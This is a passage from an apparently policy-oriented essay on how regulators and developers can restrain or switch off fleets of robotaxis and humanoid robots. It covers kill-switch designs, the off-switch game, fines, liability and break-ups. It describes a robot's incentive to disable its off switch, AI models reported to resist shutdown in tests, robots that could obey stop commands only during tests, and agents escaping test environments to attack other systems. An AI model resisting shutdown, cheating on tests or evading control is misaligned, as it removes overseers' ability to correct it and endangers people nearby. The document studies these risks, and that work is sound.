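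The order was also easy to give because passengers had other options. They can take an Uber or a Lyft, drive themselves, or stay in a Waymo that uses slower streets. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) predicts longer routes and perhaps higher costs than with those rivals. Nobody's job or medical treatment depended on a Waymo using Route 101. The case is good evidence that a regulator can restrain a developer with a few thousand machines and plenty of competitors, but it doesn't show whether a regulator could still do so once people depend on the machines.

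### Cruise and the crash video

In 2023 the DMV had much more difficulty with Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. That August, Cruise cars blocked emergency vehicles, froze at junctions and collided with a fire engine. At the time, the DMV's only formal powers were to suspend or revoke a permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). It didn't want to shut Cruise down, so it persuaded the company to halve its fleet.

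On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then moved again, dragging her 20 feet. The DMV said the video Cruise showed it the next day ended before the dragging. The department learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash.

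Cruise said it had shown the full video. A law firm it hired later reported that staff had tried to play all of it for officials, but that a poor internet connection interrupted it in some meetings and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. If so, the staff may not have meant to deceive anyone, but the DMV still didn't learn about the dragging, the most important fact about the crash, from Cruise.

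Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the United States two days after the suspension. It never got its driverless permits back, and its robotaxis never returned to service. General Motors decided in 2024 to stop funding the service.

The DMV acted faster against Waymo than against Cruise, but two cases aren't enough to establish why. The DMV had more flexible powers by 2026, and the public had already seen a video of the Waymo on Interstate 280. In the Cruise case, the DMV first had to find out what had happened.

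Cruise's suspension probably made other companies more careful about what they tell the DMV. Under the current rules, misrepresenting safety information is alone enough for immediate suspension, but the rule deters only companies that expect to be caught. The DMV caught Cruise's omission because another agency knew about the dragging. If Cruise had been the only source, the DMV might have left the permits in place for months.

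A company can also respond to restraint by leaving. After a 2021 crash, California's DMV took away the driverless testing permit of Pony.ai, another robotaxi company. It later restored permission to test with a safety driver, suspended it over the drivers' safety violations, and then restored it again. Pony.ai has since moved its operations out of California and now runs cars in China. California protected its roads from the company's mistakes, but it no longer has any say over how the company develops its software.

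### Rules for humanoid robots

None of the European Union, the United States and China requires a general permit like California's before a humanoid can start work. They rely mostly on product and workplace rules, which let a developer sell a robot once it has met certain requirements. A regulator then has to find a reason to remove it.

#### The European Union

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027. Before selling a machine, a manufacturer must assess its risks, design it to reduce them and document the results. Manufacturers can do this assessment themselves for most machines, but an independent body must check systems that use self-evolving machine learning to perform a safety function, such as stopping an arm before it hits someone. It is unclear whether this requirement covers an AI model that stays fixed between the developer's updates. Many humanoids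 run on such models, so a developer might argue that its robot needs no outside check.

Updates raise a similar difficulty. The regulation treats an updated machine as a new product, which needs a new assessment, only if the update affects safety in certain ways and the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it. A developer that plans to teach its robots new tasks is supposed to cover the risks in its original assessment, but it may not know in 2027 what they will be able to do in 2029.

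If a robot on the market turns out to be dangerous, a national authority can require the company to fix, withdraw or recall it. The authority must investigate first and give its reasons. If the company does nothing, the authority can ban the robot within its own country and notify the other member states. If no member state or the European Commission objects within three months, every member state must take suitable measures too. Waymo could choose whether to extend California's halt to Arizona, but a robot maker that lost such a case in Belgium would face restrictions in 27 countries whether it agreed or not, though this would take much longer than six days.

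#### The United States

US regulators' power to order a robot out of service depends on where it works. In a warehouse, the main regulator is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates the employer that uses the robot, not the developer that built it. OSHA relies largely on employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards. If it finds an imminent danger and the employer won't act, OSHA has to ask a federal court to stop the work. An employer that contests an ordinary citation in good faith usually doesn't have to correct the hazard until a review commission has ruled.

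Some states have stronger powers. California's workplace regulator can immediately ban the use of a dangerous machine by attaching a notice to it, without going to court. Such a notice would be very effective against one humanoid in one warehouse, but if the same software fault affected 500 warehouses in 30 states, it would do little about the other warehouses.

In a home, the same robot would normally fall under the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Companies must tell the commission within 24 hours if they have evidence of a substantial hazard. The commission can order a recall after a formal hearing, which may take years, or sue if the danger is imminent. In practice, it mostly negotiates with companies, and public warnings give it some leverage. After a child died, it warned families with small children on 17 April 2021 to stop using Peloton's Tread+ treadmill. Peloton called the warning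 inaccurate, then agreed on 5 May to recall about 125,000 machines.

Consumer recalls also depend on owners to act. In 2017 the commission estimated that people returned or repaired only about 6% of the recalled products they already had at home. The rate would be much higher for humanoid robots that download updates automatically, provided new software can fix the problem. But if a faulty motor makes a robot grip hard enough to break a child's wrist, someone has to collect the robot.

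#### China

China has the most humanoids and is planning the most specific rules. On 2 December 2026 its industry ministry published a plan for nine mandatory national standards, according to N1's *Kina uvodi obavezne etičke standarde za humanoidne robote* (2026). One would cover ethics, and others would cover electrical and mechanical safety, chargers, data and the management of complete machines. Global Times reported that the ethics standard would require robots to identify themselves as robots for as long as they are switched on, and to ask for explicit confirmation before intimate physical contact.

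None of this is law yet. The ministry gave the public until 9 December to comment on whether to begin drafting the standards, and each draft is then due within 18 months. If the work starts this month and takes all 18 months, the drafts will be ready around June 2028. The ministry would still have to approve them and set a date for companies to comply.

The main drafters of the ethics standard include Peking University, a state standards institute, and three of the companies it would regulate, UBTECH, Unitree and AgiBot. Robot makers know more than anyone about how their machines fail, so the standard would probably be worse without them. But it would be worrying if they also decided how strict it should be.

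China has some powers in the meantime. Its market regulator can already order companies to recall defective consumer products, and from 29 December exporters will need licences to ship certain legged robots abroad. An export licence puts the burden of proof on the company, much as California's permits do, but it is meant to control military technology rather than to protect people near humanoid robots.

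### Whether bodies make machines easier to regulate

Embodiment may help regulators because they can see robots, count them and put number plates on them, whereas a software agent can do harm without any passer-by noticing. The driver of a patrol car noticed the Waymo on Interstate 280 immediately, and a video of it soon spread online.

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later. In the Waymo case, by contrast, the DMV took six days to learn of the incidents, judge them and issue an order.

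The comparison exaggerates the advantage of having a body. The six days ended with an order and the 84 days with a notice, so they measure different things. Part of the Australian delay may also have come from OpenAI not noticing what its agent had done, rather than from reluctance to report it. Long delays can happen with driverless cars too. The first of Waymo's Phoenix incidents happened on 11 April, when a car drove past a ramp closure sign into a construction zone. Waymo described it in the recall report it filed on 17 June, 67 days later. NHTSA may have heard about it earlier, but no video from Phoenix was seen nationwide.

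People can also see a machine without learning what they need to know about it. The Cruise crash happened on a public street in San Francisco, but the DMV learned only from another government agency that the car had dragged a pedestrian. Two Waymos that look identical may run different software, and only the company can easily tell which one has a given fix.

Counting the machines in use is also hard. NHTSA knew that the recall covered exactly 3,871 cars because Waymo owned them all and supplied the number. Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026, by contrast, range from about 19,000 to 40,000. China's proposed tamper-proof identifiers would help investigators trace a robot to its maker after an accident, but regulators couldn't use them to find the homes that have other robots of the same model unless someone also had to keep a register.

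The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 shows how little it can help to see a problem. Waymo's cars stopped in the streets 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Everyone nearby could see them, and the city's dispatchers called the company 31 times to get them moved. On one call, they were on hold for 53 minutes. In the end, the mayor phoned Waymo's chief executive and demanded that he clear the streets.

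The rules have since improved. From July 2026, companies must answer emergency officials within 30 seconds and tell their cars to leave an area within two minutes of an official closing it to them. They must also report cars that get stuck in traffic, which the DMV had previously learned about from social media and the news. These changes gave officials information and authority that they hadn't gained from seeing the cars.

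Embodiment therefore helps most when a machine does something obviously dangerous in public. It helps much less with a home robot, which may run for years without an inspector seeing it, or with a fault that shows up only when someone compares thousands of incidents. A law requiring developers to report serious incidents within a few days could considerably narrow the gap between robots and software agents, because the developer usually has the best records for both.

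### The same order in a city's hospitals

California could stop Waymo's freeway rides because passengers had other ways to travel. Suppose instead that a city's hospitals have 4,000 beds and depend on one developer's humanoid robots. Cleaning, deliveries and lifting patients take 5,000 shifts a day, of which the robots work 3,000 and people work 2,000.

On a Thursday, three robots drop patients while moving them from bed to wheelchair. Six days later, the city's regulator, which has the same powers as the DMV, finds an imminent hazard. The developer will cooperate, and the robots will stop when it tells them to.

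If the regulator orders all the robots out of service, the hospitals lose 3,000 shifts a day. With overtime, agency staff and help from the army, they might cover 900 of those shifts in the first week. People would then be working 2,900 shifts a day, enough to staff 2,320 beds, and the hospitals would have to close the other 1,680. The regulator probably wouldn't issue the order, and would be right not to, because it would protect a few patients a week from falls while forcing hospitals to turn hundreds away from treatment.

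A narrower order would work much better. If the robots spend 600 of their shifts lifting patients, the regulator can ban them from lifting and let them continue cleaning and delivering medicines. The 900 replacement shifts more than cover the 600 lost shifts, so no beds close. This is the same approach as closing the freeways and leaving the streets open. The advantage of a narrower order is a strong reason to give regulators options short of complete suspension.

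Limiting the robots to safe tasks wouldn't help if the fault affected everything they do. If attackers could take control of any robot, for example, no task would be safe, and the city would still be 2,100 shifts short. If it could train enough people to cover 300 more shifts each week, it would need seven more weeks to replace the robots completely. By the test used for lost control in general, the hospitals' dependence would be reversible, although withdrawing the robots would be slow and very disruptive.

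Reliance on the robots would also change who has to prove what in practice. Waymo has to convince the DMV before it can return to California's freeways, and the department can wait. Formally, the hospital robots' developer would also have to convince its regulator. But the regulator would have to explain every closed bed to patients, doctors and the mayor, who would press it to accept the first plausible fix. The developer would know this, and that the city was therefore unlikely to keep all its robots out of service for long. It would have to take a ban that only stopped the robots from lifting more seriously, because the city could keep that in force for months.

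## Who can switch a fleet of robots off

The regulator in the hospital example could count on the robots to stop as soon as their developer told them to. If the developer refused, or the robots ignored the command, someone would need another way to stop them. An off switch can be a button on one robot, a command to a million robots, or a software licence that expires. Each is controlled by different people, works at a different speed and fails for different reasons, and some leave the robot in a dangerous position.

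### A button on the robot

Anyone within reach can press a robot's emergency stop button, and it works in a fraction of a second. A manufacturer can wire the button to cut power to the motors directly, so that it works even when the software has failed. But to stop 300 robots this way, people have to find each one and get close to it while it may be swinging its arms.

Stopping a two-legged robot can be dangerous. A factory arm bolted to the floor won't topple if it loses power, but a humanoid needs power to balance. Some humanoids weigh nearly 200 pounds, and a safety engineer quoted in Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* said that one that loses power "can fall over and crush you". Humanoid makers said they knew of no case in which a humanoid had killed or seriously hurt someone.

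Some companies have designed gentler stops. According to the founder of the German company Neura Robotics, its 176-pound humanoid, 4NE1, tries to recover its balance if a knee joint stops responding, and collapses onto itself if it can't. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how the latest humanoid from Agility Robotics, an American company, drops to its knees when a person comes round the corner. Kneeling takes power and working software, though, so it wouldn't help if the battery failed.

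No international safety standard for balancing robots exists yet. In June 2026, a committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was reviewing a draft standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that could become unstable without power. According to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다*, more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and hope to publish it around May 2028. It will be voluntary, but customers and regulators can require companies to follow it.

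The draft covers only industrial workplaces where the public is excluded or has restricted access, so it would not apply to a humanoid in someone's home. A separate ISO standard covers service robots in personal and commercial use, and its revision had reached the final approval stage by June.

A robot that freezes while lowering a patient into a wheelchair may hurt the patient even if it stays upright. In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) recommends that engineers decide in advance how a robot should end each action, then test the robot by withdrawing its permission at random moments and comparing its behavior with the plan.

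### The operator's remote stop

A hospital or warehouse can stop all the robots on its site from a control room, usually within seconds. The simplest method is to send a stop command over the local network, but this fails if the network is down or jammed. Alternatively, the control room can send a constant signal that permits the robots to keep working, and they stop when they lose it. Jamming the signal then stops the robots. But every network fault also interrupts the work, so a manager under pressure may disable the feature.

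The operator's other weakness is that it can stop only the robots it runs. If one developer's robots work for 200 companies, stopping them all this way requires each company to decide to stop, and each loses money by doing so.

### The developer's fleet-wide command

A developer can send commands to its machines wherever they are and choose which activities to stop. During its freeway halt in November, Waymo kept testing cars on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, according to Kelety. A stop command can take effect within seconds and leaves the machines powered, so a robot can put down what it is carrying and walk to its charger.

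The command fails if the developer won't send it, if a machine is offline, or if a fault or an altered program makes the machine ignore it. Suppose a developer has a million robots at work, 97% of them are online, and 99% of those obey a stop command:

- 970,000 robots receive the command.
- 960,300 of them stop (970,000 × 0.99).
- 9,700 receive the command and keep running.
- 30,000 never receive it.

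This leaves 39,700 robots running, of which 30,000 are offline and 9,700 failed to shut down. If the failures were random glitches, a second command would stop all but about 97 of the 9,700. If a software fault caused them, repeating the command would stop none of them. In either case, the 30,000 offline robots would keep running.

For a fleet of cleaning robots, this is a very good result. If a fault gives each robot a one-in-10,000 chance of injuring someone each day, the command cuts expected injuries from 100 a day to about four. Owners can deal with the remaining robots by pressing the button or shutting them in a cupboard.

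For an armed fleet, the same percentages could be disastrous. The 39,700 robots still running would be a serious opponent for the 60,000 police and soldiers of the imaginary country whose parliament worried about a developer's robots. Nobody could safely walk up to these robots to switch them off. Anyone planning to misuse armed robots would disconnect them first, so the ones still running wouldn't be a random sample. Armies may also want weapons that keep working without a radio link, as some Ukrainian drones already do, so far fewer than 97% might be reachable. To leave no more than 100 of a million robots running, the command would have to stop 99.99% of them.

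### Cutting off remote computing

If a robot relies on a data centre to decide what to do, whoever controls the data centre, the network or their electricity can stop the robot, and it can't prevent this. Developers often rent computing from another company, so the power to stop a fleet may belong to a business that has no other involvement with the robots. How quickly a robot stops depends on how long it can operate without the data centre.

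A fleet can also shut down by accident. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis belonging to Baidu, a Chinese internet and AI company, stopped on roads in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) that some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, and their passengers were afraid to get out because traffic was passing on both sides. Local media said some people sat inside for nearly two hours.

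*萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026), a column on the Chinese site 凤凰网, says the cars were programmed to stop where they were if they lost contact with Baidu's remote computers, and that this is what happened. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because Baidu had not published the cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026). The column also mentions several rear-end collisions. Baidu suspended its service across the city the day after the stoppage and resumed it only in August, in a few outlying districts.

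It is sensible for an automated car to stop on the spot in a car park, but dangerous on a ring road. The final draft of a mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June, required automated cars to handle a lost connection themselves rather than leave it to remote staff. The published standard, which also covers remote assistance, takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to TechNode.

Such a rule makes driverless cars safer in an outage, but it could weaken this off switch, since a car that can work without a connection may keep driving after the connection is cut. A regulator can avoid the conflict by requiring disconnected cars to drive to the roadside and park. Cutting the connection would then still stop them, which it would not do if they were allowed to go on collecting passengers.

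### A licence that runs out

Software can also stop a robot unless someone regularly renews its permission to operate. Suppose each robot needs a new digital licence every 24 hours, which the issuer (the developer, a regulator or both) signs with a secret key. If the issuer stops signing and renewals are spread evenly through the day, half the robots will have stopped after 12 hours, and all those working as designed will have stopped after 24. This is much too slow to stop a robot that is hurting someone.

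The advantage of an expiring licence is that it also stops robots that are offline. In the fleet of a million, the licences of the 30,000 unreachable robots would expire like all the others. If 1% of the whole fleet ignored an expired licence, 10,000 robots would keep running, compared with 39,700 under a shutdown signal. Anyone who wanted to keep an armed fleet running would have to alter the robots' software or clocks, or steal the key, because blocking the signal would no longer work.

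The licence ends at a set time, so the robot can finish lowering the patient and sit down before then. But a computer failure at the issuer could stop a whole fleet that had nothing wrong with it. An earthquake that destroyed the phone network could stop rescue robots a day later, when people most needed them. A 30-day licence would reduce this danger, but the public could then wait up to a month for a deliberate stop.

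### Whether a robot would allow it

Most of these switches rely on the robot's software to carry out the stop. A robot could have a reason to prevent the stop even if nobody programmed it to value its own survival. If its only goal is to fetch coffee, it can't do that once it is switched off.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a robot would do better by leaving its off switch alone. In the model, the robot wants whatever is good for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch, or switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

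Suppose a hospital robot plans to move a patient to another ward. It estimates a 70% chance that the move would serve the nurse's purposes, worth 10 points, and a 30% chance that it would be harmful, worth −10. The nurse knows which is true.

| Robot's choice | If the move is good | If the move is harmful | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
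| Tell the nurse and wait | 10 | 0, because she switches it off | 7 |

Waiting is worth three points more than acting, because the nurse's decision gives the robot information it lacks. In general, if *U* is the value of the plan and π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows it, the robot's incentive to leave the switch alone is

Δ = E[π(*U*) · *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where E means the average over the robot's beliefs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the human always chooses correctly. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad.

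But people make mistakes. If the nurse chooses wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 7 − 10*e*, so the robot should wait only if she errs less than 30% of the time. If the robot is instead 99% sure that the move is good, acting at once is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10*e*, so it should wait only if she errs less than 1% of the time. A confident robot with a fallible supervisor therefore has a reason to disable its off switch.

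Sometimes that would be the right decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a lone toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a robot would make the same calculation when it is confident and wrong, which is when people most need the switch.

The original paper assumed particular mathematical forms for the robot's beliefs and the human's errors. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic and solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of errors. It finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models players who can't observe everything. This matters for a fleet because a regulator who orders a stop may know less than the robots about what is happening in a particular ward, but more about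 accidents elsewhere.

The theory doesn't settle whose decisions a robot should defer to. A robot built to serve its developer could let the developer stop it and still have a reason to resist the public. An order to stop is also useful evidence of what the person it serves wants only if it comes from that person. The robot might therefore ignore an order from a thief, and it could mistake a regulator's order for a thief's. Researchers have found that some AI models resisted shutdown in tests, so it would be unwise to give up switches that don't depend on the software to work.

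### Machines that manufacturers have locked

An off switch also gives whoever controls it power over everyone who relies on the machines. The public might use it to stop a dangerous fleet, but its holder could also use it to punish a customer or threaten a city. Two disputes over machines without advanced AI show that possession of the machine and control of its software both matter.

In 2022 Russian troops took 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. They moved some of them more than 700 miles to Chechnya, but the machines wouldn't work because someone had locked them remotely, according to a CNN report carried by CTV News. DW makes clear that the story rests on one unnamed source. Accounts differ on who locked the machines. Farm Equipment credits the dealer, Agrotek, while The Drive notes that the reports don't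 identify who did it.

If the account is right, a remote lock worked against people who had complete physical control of the machines. Few people outside Russia would object to that use. But whoever locked a stolen combine could presumably also lock a farmer's own combine in the middle of a harvest, and the farmer would have little to bargain with while it was locked.

In Poland, regional trains made by Newag kept breaking down around the time that independent workshops serviced them. Hackers from a group called Dragon Sector examined the trains' software on behalf of one workshop, SPS. According to Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026), they found that the software locked some trains after they had stood idle for too many days, and locked others when satellite positioning showed they were at rival workshops. The hackers got the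 trains running again.

Newag denies programming its trains to punish owners who used other workshops, but outside experts describe the locks as deliberate. 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Repaired Trains the Manufacturer Artificially Bricked* reports that the company demanded that operators take the repaired trains out of service. Newag is also suing the hackers and SPS for more than 11.5 million zlotys in total, partly for copyright infringement. It argues that outsiders who alter its code could endanger passengers.

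If the hackers are right, the trains contained an off switch that their owners didn't know about, and the manufacturer used it to protect its repair business. The case also shows that skilled people with access to a machine can remove a lock. That helped the railways, but a militia with a captured robot and good programmers might be able to remove a government's stop command in the same way.

### Threatening a city that depends on the switch

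The more a city relies on its robots, the more a criminal, a hostile state or a developer in a dispute can gain by threatening to stop them. In the hospital example, the regulator held back because beds would close. A criminal who stole the developer's stop command wouldn't have to care about the beds and could demand a ransom.

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most concentrated on physical safety, with fewer on cybersecurity. Leaving out the fleet-wide stop would remove one target for intruders, but if a faulty update reached a million robots, people would have to stop each one with its own button. An intruder who could send such an update could do harm without a stop command.

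### One key or several

If only the developer can shut down a whole fleet, it can respond quickly and knows its machines best, but the public can't stop the fleet without its cooperation. For many countries, that developer would be foreign, since Chinese companies make most of the world's humanoids, and the developer's own government might tell it when to shut the robots down.

A shutdown key held by the state would work even if the developer refused to cooperate. But a government could use it against its opponents, and a breach at one government office could expose every fleet in the country. Global Times reports that China's proposed ethics standard would let users turn off a robot's emotional mode with one touch, but it does not mention a state-held key for stopping a whole fleet.

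With split keys, robots would stop only if enough holders agreed. Suppose the developer, the regulator and a court each have a key. Each has a 90% chance of being available within an hour, and each has a 5% chance in any year of losing its key to an intruder. If these chances are independent, the arrangements compare as follows:

| Keys needed to stop the fleet | Chance that a justified stop is possible within an hour | Chance in a year that an intruder can stop the fleet |
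|---|---|---|
| The only key | 90% | 5% |
| Any two of three | 97.2% | 0.7% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.01% |

If the developer, the regulator and the court each hold a key, requiring any two to switch off the fleet is better than relying on a single key, both for overriding the developer and for keeping intruders out. The regulator and the court can together stop the fleet when the developer refuses, but neither can do it alone. Requiring all three keys keeps intruders out best, but gives the developer a veto.

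The advantage depends on the holders being independent. A president who controls both the regulator and the court has two keys. If all three holders store their keys with the same security company, one break-in might expose them all. Requiring two keys would be too slow when a robot is hurting someone, so the number required should depend on how many robots a command would stop. A nurse should be able to stop one robot by herself, and a hospital manager should be able to stop all the robots on a ward, but stopping every robot in the country should take two keys.

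California already divides control of robotaxis to some extent, though not with split keys. According to the California DMV, the state's rules let a local emergency official order a developer to clear its cars from an area, and they give emergency crews access to each car's manual override. If a developer ignored the order, the crews could still move its cars one at a time, but the official could not command the fleet.

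Split keys have a similar weakness, because the developer normally writes the software that checks them. The developer could send out an update that makes the robots ignore the regulator's key, and perhaps nobody would notice until the regulator tried to use it. The regulator would need to examine updates before they reached the fleet, regularly test the stop command on working robots, and have a way to penalize the developer for cheating.

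## Fines, liability, break-ups and supplies as pressure on the company

A regulator that holds a key for stopping robots still needs a way to punish a developer whose update makes the robots ignore the key. The developer can be pressured through its finances, shareholders, customers and suppliers. Fines and damages cost it money, a court can split it into smaller companies, and governments or suppliers can withhold contracts, chips, parts or electricity.

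### Fines

If a company cares only about money, a fine deters it when

*p* × *F* > *G*,

where *p* is the probability that the company ends up paying, *F* is the size of the fine and *G* is what the company gains by breaking the rule. To collect, the regulator has to discover the violation, prove it and win any appeal, so *p* can be small even when the violation is serious.

The European Union's AI Act caps fines for developers of general-purpose AI models at 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent is about 11 days of revenue. In September 2026 Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's revenue was running at nearly $70 billion a year. If that figure is right, the largest possible fine would be about $2.1 billion.

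Suppose a developer of that size could release a model early by skipping a safety evaluation that the law requires. How likely the fine must be depends on what the early release is worth:

| Gain from skipping the evaluation | Probability of the full fine needed to deter |
|---|---|
| $100 million | About 5% |
| $500 million | About 24% |
| $1 billion | About 48% |
| $3 billion | Even a certain fine would not deter |

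The last row is plausible for a company that takes in about $190 million a day, if being first wins customers who stay for years. The maximum fine also depends on the previous financial year's revenue, which favours fast-growing companies. If a developer's revenue has tripled since then, the maximum fine is less than four days of its current revenue.

Volkswagen shows how much the probability of being caught matters. From about 2008, it sold some 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during the test. Volkswagen has since paid more than €30 billion in fines, compensation and buy-backs, and an American court sent one of its managers to prison for seven years. Those penalties would have deterred almost any company that expected to be caught, but the cars passed their tests for years, until university researchers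 measured the exhaust on the road. A robot developer could cheat in much the same way, by building robots that obey the regulator's stop command only during tests.

European regulators have few people to do that kind of checking. The unit that evaluates AI models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Developers must report serious incidents themselves, but Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, said the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. She also said the European Commission, the EU's executive, had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

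In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection and antitrust law. One of its officials confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It typically negotiates an order that lasts for years, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012, and in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of the previous year's revenue, for breaking it. Facebook's share price rose when news of the sum got out, apparently because investors had feared something worse.

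Wide deployment probably wouldn't weaken fines much. A fine set as a percentage of revenue grows with the company, though so does the gain from breaking the rules. A fixed fine loses force as the company grows, since a €15 million penalty that would ruin a start-up would hardly affect a company with a million robots. With more robots in public, more people would also witness violations, but a staff of 36 can follow up only a limited number of reports.

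### Closing a market

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the European market, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). If a developer with $70 billion in yearly revenue earned a fifth of it in Europe, losing that market would cost it about $38 million a day. After 55 days its losses would equal the maximum fine, and they would continue until it complied. The developer also couldn't pay and carry on, as it might with a fine, because the restriction would stop it from selling in Europe.

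The Commission has not yet barred a general-purpose model from the market under these powers, or fined a developer. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. In the best-known case, more than 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. ECO reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened and which took place in Europe.

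The European Commission may soon go beyond requesting information from Anthropic and OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The report relied on unnamed sources, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

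Any case would begin with a dispute about whether the AI Act applies. Some lawyers argue that it covers models on the market but not models still in testing. A Commission official replied that the Act applies once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. If the Commission loses that argument, the incidents that worried it most will fall outside its powers.

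The EU uses stronger penalties for practices it bans outright. Since 2 December, companies that offer AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent have risked fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover (about 26 days of revenue) or €35 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

Once European hospitals relied on one developer's model, restricting it would hurt patients immediately, while the developer could draw on its savings and its sales elsewhere. The developer's home government might also retaliate. Bloomberg notes that President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. Wide deployment would make a restriction more damaging to both Europe and the developer.

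### Liability and insurance

Injured people can sue a robot developer even if no regulator acts against it. Suppose a robot in an American warehouse breaks a worker's arm. The employer's insurance normally pays for treatment and part of the lost wages, whoever was at fault. In return, the worker usually can't sue the employer, but can sue the robot's maker if the robot was defective. If the accident happens in someone's home, the owner may be liable for using the robot carelessly, a remote operator for steering it badly, and the developer for defective software. 1X could be liable as both the developer and the operator of its NEO robot.

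Proving that software was defective can be extremely hard for someone who has never seen the code. New EU rules make this easier for products sold after 9 December 2026. They treat software as a product, and an injured person doesn't have to show that the developer was careless. If the technology is so complicated that proof would be excessively difficult, a court may presume the defect, and the developer must then disprove it. The developer is also responsible for defects it introduces later through updates.

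Even large damages for one accident can be small for the company that owes them. In August 2025 a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash in which a car using its Autopilot driving system killed a young woman and badly injured her boyfriend. Tesla blamed the driver and contested the verdict. The sum is about one day of Tesla's revenue. But if the same fault injures a thousand people, a thousand lawsuits can follow, so liability puts more pressure on a developer as its machines spread. Liability works less well when nobody can trace the harm to one robot, and it fails when a disaster costs more than the developer can pay.

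#### When insurers refuse

Insurers can stop a deployment without proving anything. If the law requires insurance, or if a hospital's bank won't lend without it, a robot that nobody will insure can't be deployed. California, for example, requires companies that test driverless cars to show that they can pay $5 million in damages. But a company can meet this requirement with its own money, so insurers have much less power over the richest developers.

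Insurers can readily price accidents that happen independently. If 10,000 robots cause an average of $100 in damage each year, an insurer can expect to pay about $1 million and charge slightly more. But robots that run the same software don't fail independently. If one faulty update made 1% of them injure someone, at $500,000 per injury, the insurer would owe $50 million at once. For a fleet of a million robots, it would owe $5 billion. Wide deployment gives insurers better data about ordinary accidents but makes the worst case much harder to cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI.

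When insurers have refused to cover a risk, governments have responded by taking it on themselves. In the 1950s American insurers would cover a nuclear reactor for only $60 million, and electricity companies were unwilling to build reactors on those terms. In 1957 Congress capped the industry's liability and promised up to $500 million of public money per accident. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers gave airlines a week's notice that they would withdraw most of their cover for harm to people on the ground from war and terrorism. Governments in America and Europe stepped in within days, because the airlines would otherwise have stopped flying. If hospitals depended on robots, a government would very likely do the same for robot developers, in which case the insurers' refusal would not restrain them.

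### Break-ups

A court can weaken a powerful company permanently by dividing it. In the United States, this takes years, because the Justice Department or the FTC has to sue, prove that the company broke antitrust law and persuade a judge that a break-up is the right remedy.

| Company | From lawsuit to remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | 1906 to 1911, about five years | 34 separate companies |
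| AT&T | 1974 to 1984, about nine years | Seven regional telephone companies, and a smaller AT&T that kept long-distance calls and equipment |
| Google (internet search) | 2020 to 2025, almost five years before appeals | No break-up; a ban on exclusive contracts and an order to share some search data with rivals |

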